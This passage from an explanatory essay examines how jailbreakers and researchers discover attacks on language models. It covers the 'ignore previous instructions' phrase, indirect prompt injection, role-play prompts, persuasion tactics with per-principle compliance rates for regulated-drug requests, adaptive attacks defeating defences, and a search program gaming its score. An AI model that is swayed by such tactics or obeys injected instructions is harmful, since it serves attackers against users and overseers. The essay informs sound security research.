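Understanding can still help. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin pointed out that the students hadn't tinkered at random and had avoided changes that made the wheel worse in every way. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another experiment with the same basic design in which understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* questions whether such experiments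 reveal much about how early humans developed tools, but this objection matters less for prompting, which educated people do at a screen.

Jailbreaking shares two conditions that helped the students. Feedback is quick, because a refusal appears within seconds, and people copy each other's successes. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, selectively copying successes is enough for this kind of improvement. The "alchemists" whom Inie and colleagues interviewed also tended to work by copying successes selectively.

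Jailbreakers are worse off than the students in other ways. The students got an exact speed for every wheel that reached the bottom, while a jailbreaker often gets only a yes or a no, which can change from one sample to the next. The students could also see their predecessors' poor attempts, which screenshots of jailbreaks usually leave out. Companies keep updating their models, whereas the laws of physics stayed the same during the experiment. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding can keep working while the situation stays the same, but that people often need to know why a technique worked to adapt it to a new situation.

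### Discoveries that came before the papers

In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 obeying text that told it to ignore its previous instructions. Developers were building products by writing an instruction, such as a request to translate something, and putting the user's text after it. They assumed the model would follow their instruction and treat the user's text only as material to work on. Goodside's examples showed that the model could instead obey commands in the user's text.

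Willison named this attack "prompt injection" the same month, after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a name. In both attacks, the software receives trusted instructions and untrusted text together and can treat the untrusted text as instructions.

Researchers later found that the weakness extended well beyond one phrase. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, so the user may be the victim rather than the attacker. Developers at first defended their systems with short instructions of their own, which attackers soon learned to override.

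The original phrase now works less well. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to email an AI agent and trick it into revealing a secret. Messages that told the agent to ignore its instructions failed immediately. Goodside had found a real weakness, but someone who copied only his wording would have learned the part of the attack that was easiest to defend against.

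Users also discovered role-play before researchers explained it. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 were already inventing fictional settings, and the DAN prompt was on Reddit by 8 January. Wei and colleagues analysed why such prompts work later that year, and Lu and colleagues mapped the characters inside open models in 2026. This research confirmed that playing a character can make a model less likely to refuse, but found no truer self that the character had released. Users who believed they were freeing such a self still found an effective method, because they may type much the same prompt as someone who just wants the model to act out a scene.

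Newcomers have also done well in organised contests. Michigan Public (2023) described a contest at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. A student named Bowman, who said he had never used AI before, reached first place on the leaderboard. He had got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number by confusing it about his name. But he was studying cybersecurity, so he was not new to looking for weaknesses.

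### Talking a model round

Many users believe that flattery, pressure or a claim of authority can persuade a chatbot, as it might a person. Experiments give this belief good support when the aim is to overcome a refusal.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion made GPT-4o mini more likely to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described the principles, took part in the research. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control without the tactic. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the controls and 72.0% of the persuasive prompts.

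In May 2026, a more rigorous study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked how to make six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type (control or persuasion), 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts. The table shows the results for each principle.

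| Principle | What the prompt added | Control (%) | Persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A milder request first | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | A personal bond | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | A famous expert | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | Time running out | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favour | 24 | 31 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. But compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same. The neutral part of a prompt could therefore matter more than the tactic. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

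Knowledge at Wharton highlights one large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with requests about a steroid 6% of the time when the prompt described the person asking as a stranger, and 66% of the time when it described them as a close relative. With 500 conversations for each version, chance can't explain the difference. But this is one of 126 such comparisons, and the average effect of the unity principle was much smaller.

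The same article reports that persuasion was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. The odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying, so the overall figures give:

(0.513 / 0.487) / (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.93

This is slightly less than double, and the compliance rate rose by only about 45%. The claim could still be right if it comes from an analysis that allows for differences between models. For example, if persuasion raised one model's compliance from 10% to 20% and another's from 60% to 77%, the odds would more than double for each. But the average rates, 35% and 48.5%, would give an odds ratio of only 1.75. Knowledge at Wharton doesn't explain which calculation it used.

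### Why the effect was smaller in 2026

The gain of 16 percentage points was less than half the gain in the 2025 study. Meincke and colleagues say this isn't surprising, because the earlier model was smaller and didn't reason before answering, and the request for an insult was easier to grant. But the insults can't explain much of the difference, because compliance in the earlier study rose by almost the same amount for both requests, from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs (Schneier, 2025, *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*). The choice of drug may have mattered, since the earlier study asked about lidocaine, a common anaesthetic.

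Newer models also sometimes detected the tactic. Meincke and Shapiro say in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) that compliance then plummeted, so they had to make their prompts subtler. The 16-point gain was therefore measured with wording that experts had refined, and a cruder attempt might do nothing or backfire.

The gain would probably also be smaller for requests that models firmly refuse. The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and close decisions are the easiest to change. They counted partial answers as compliance, including ones that left out quantities or temperatures. An AI judge rated how detailed the answers were, which doesn't show whether the chemistry was correct. Its ratings correlated well with those of two people (about 0.73), but the comparison covered only 70 conversations. All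 the prompts were in English.

Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn social patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that later training rewards cooperative answers. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to comply when a prompt cited a survey of people, but not when it cited a survey of AIs. This fits their explanation, because the training text contains far more examples of people following other people than of AIs following other AIs.

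Members of the same group had found that tips and threats rarely make models more accurate. The two results are compatible, because a model that declines to describe a chemical process may already have the information, so a social cue only has to change whether it answers. The cue can't supply a fact the model never learned or make a difficult calculation easier. This comparison is indirect, since the experiments used different phrases and mostly different models.

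Meincke and colleagues suggest that treating a model like a coworker, with clear goals and encouragement, might also produce better everyday work. Clear goals probably help, but the persuasion study measured only whether models answered, so it isn't evidence that encouragement improves the answers.

### People against search programs

A program can try far more prompts than a person can. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used both programs and people to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but in tests that used fixed lists of old attacks or fairly weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

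The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to make AI agents follow planted instructions. The participants didn't know which defences they might face. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reported that they defeated all the defences, but the competition covered only five of the 12.

People and one of the search programs attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, or about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

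The programs needed good feedback too. A yes or a no wouldn't have been enough for the search program to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so Nasr and colleagues had another model score each attempt from 1 to 10. A second program learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. Against one defence, it did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them. The students with the wheel had the same advantage, since they could see when a change made it slightly faster.

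A program can also exploit a bad measure of success. In one test, a program learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Are the successes just luck?

A single screenshot of a successful prompt is weak evidence, because thousands of people have typed so many strange prompts that some were bound to work by chance. But a useless phrase that succeeds by chance will usually do much worse when someone tests it again. Some of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected worked almost every time, and the persuasive prompts worked over tens of thousands of conversations, so those effects were real, however people came across them.

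Luck could still explain who found these weaknesses. If enough people try prompts at random, some will find a real weakness without any special insight. To judge this, we need to know about the failed attempts as well, and the available records are hard to interpret.

In the competition, Nasr and colleagues reported 60 success rates for different models, with and without defences. Of these, 46 were below 10%, and a few were 0.0%. These figures don't measure skill very well, because some people may have submitted the same text repeatedly and participants could win money by shortening prompts that already worked. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff writes that HackAPrompt, a global prompt injection competition he ran, collected over 600,000 attacks, but that total doesn't show how often they succeeded.

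In Irarrázaval's test, 1,600 people sent his agent 4,000 emails in three days, and none got the secret. By June, according to Willison (2026), 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, still without success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would probably be below 0.05%, because a 0.05% chance would produce at least one success in 6,000 attempts about 95% of the time.

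In Irarrázaval's test, people made an average of three attempts each, and most of the attacks that he saw were single messages rather than conversations. He thought that someone who patiently exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. The agent also began to skip emails that looked like attacks, so many people learned nothing from their attempts. The competition gave participants the feedback that his test mostly lacked, which may help explain why they did so much better. His agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and probably more resistant model. Willison took the result as a sign that companies' training against prompt injection was working, but not as a guarantee against more sophisticated attackers.

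An announcement without any record is weaker evidence. In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. There can be good reasons to keep such a method secret, but the announcement alone doesn't show how many kinds of request it works on or whether the answers are correct. He could let an independent tester test both on requests he hadn't seen, without publishing the method.

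Better records could show whether experienced jailbreakers rely on more than luck. The jailbreakers would log every prompt before trying it, along with the model version and why they expected the prompt to work. Researchers would use a program to shuffle pieces of existing jailbreaks into a comparison set, test both sets on the same requests, and retest every success. If the jailbreakers' prompts succeeded 300 times in 10,000 attempts and the shuffled prompts 290 times, the jailbreakers' judgement would be adding very little. If the shuffled prompts succeeded only ten times, the jailbreakers would clearly know something, even if they explained it wrongly. Their logged reasons would also show whether people who understood the model found more weaknesses than people who thought they were freeing a hidden self.
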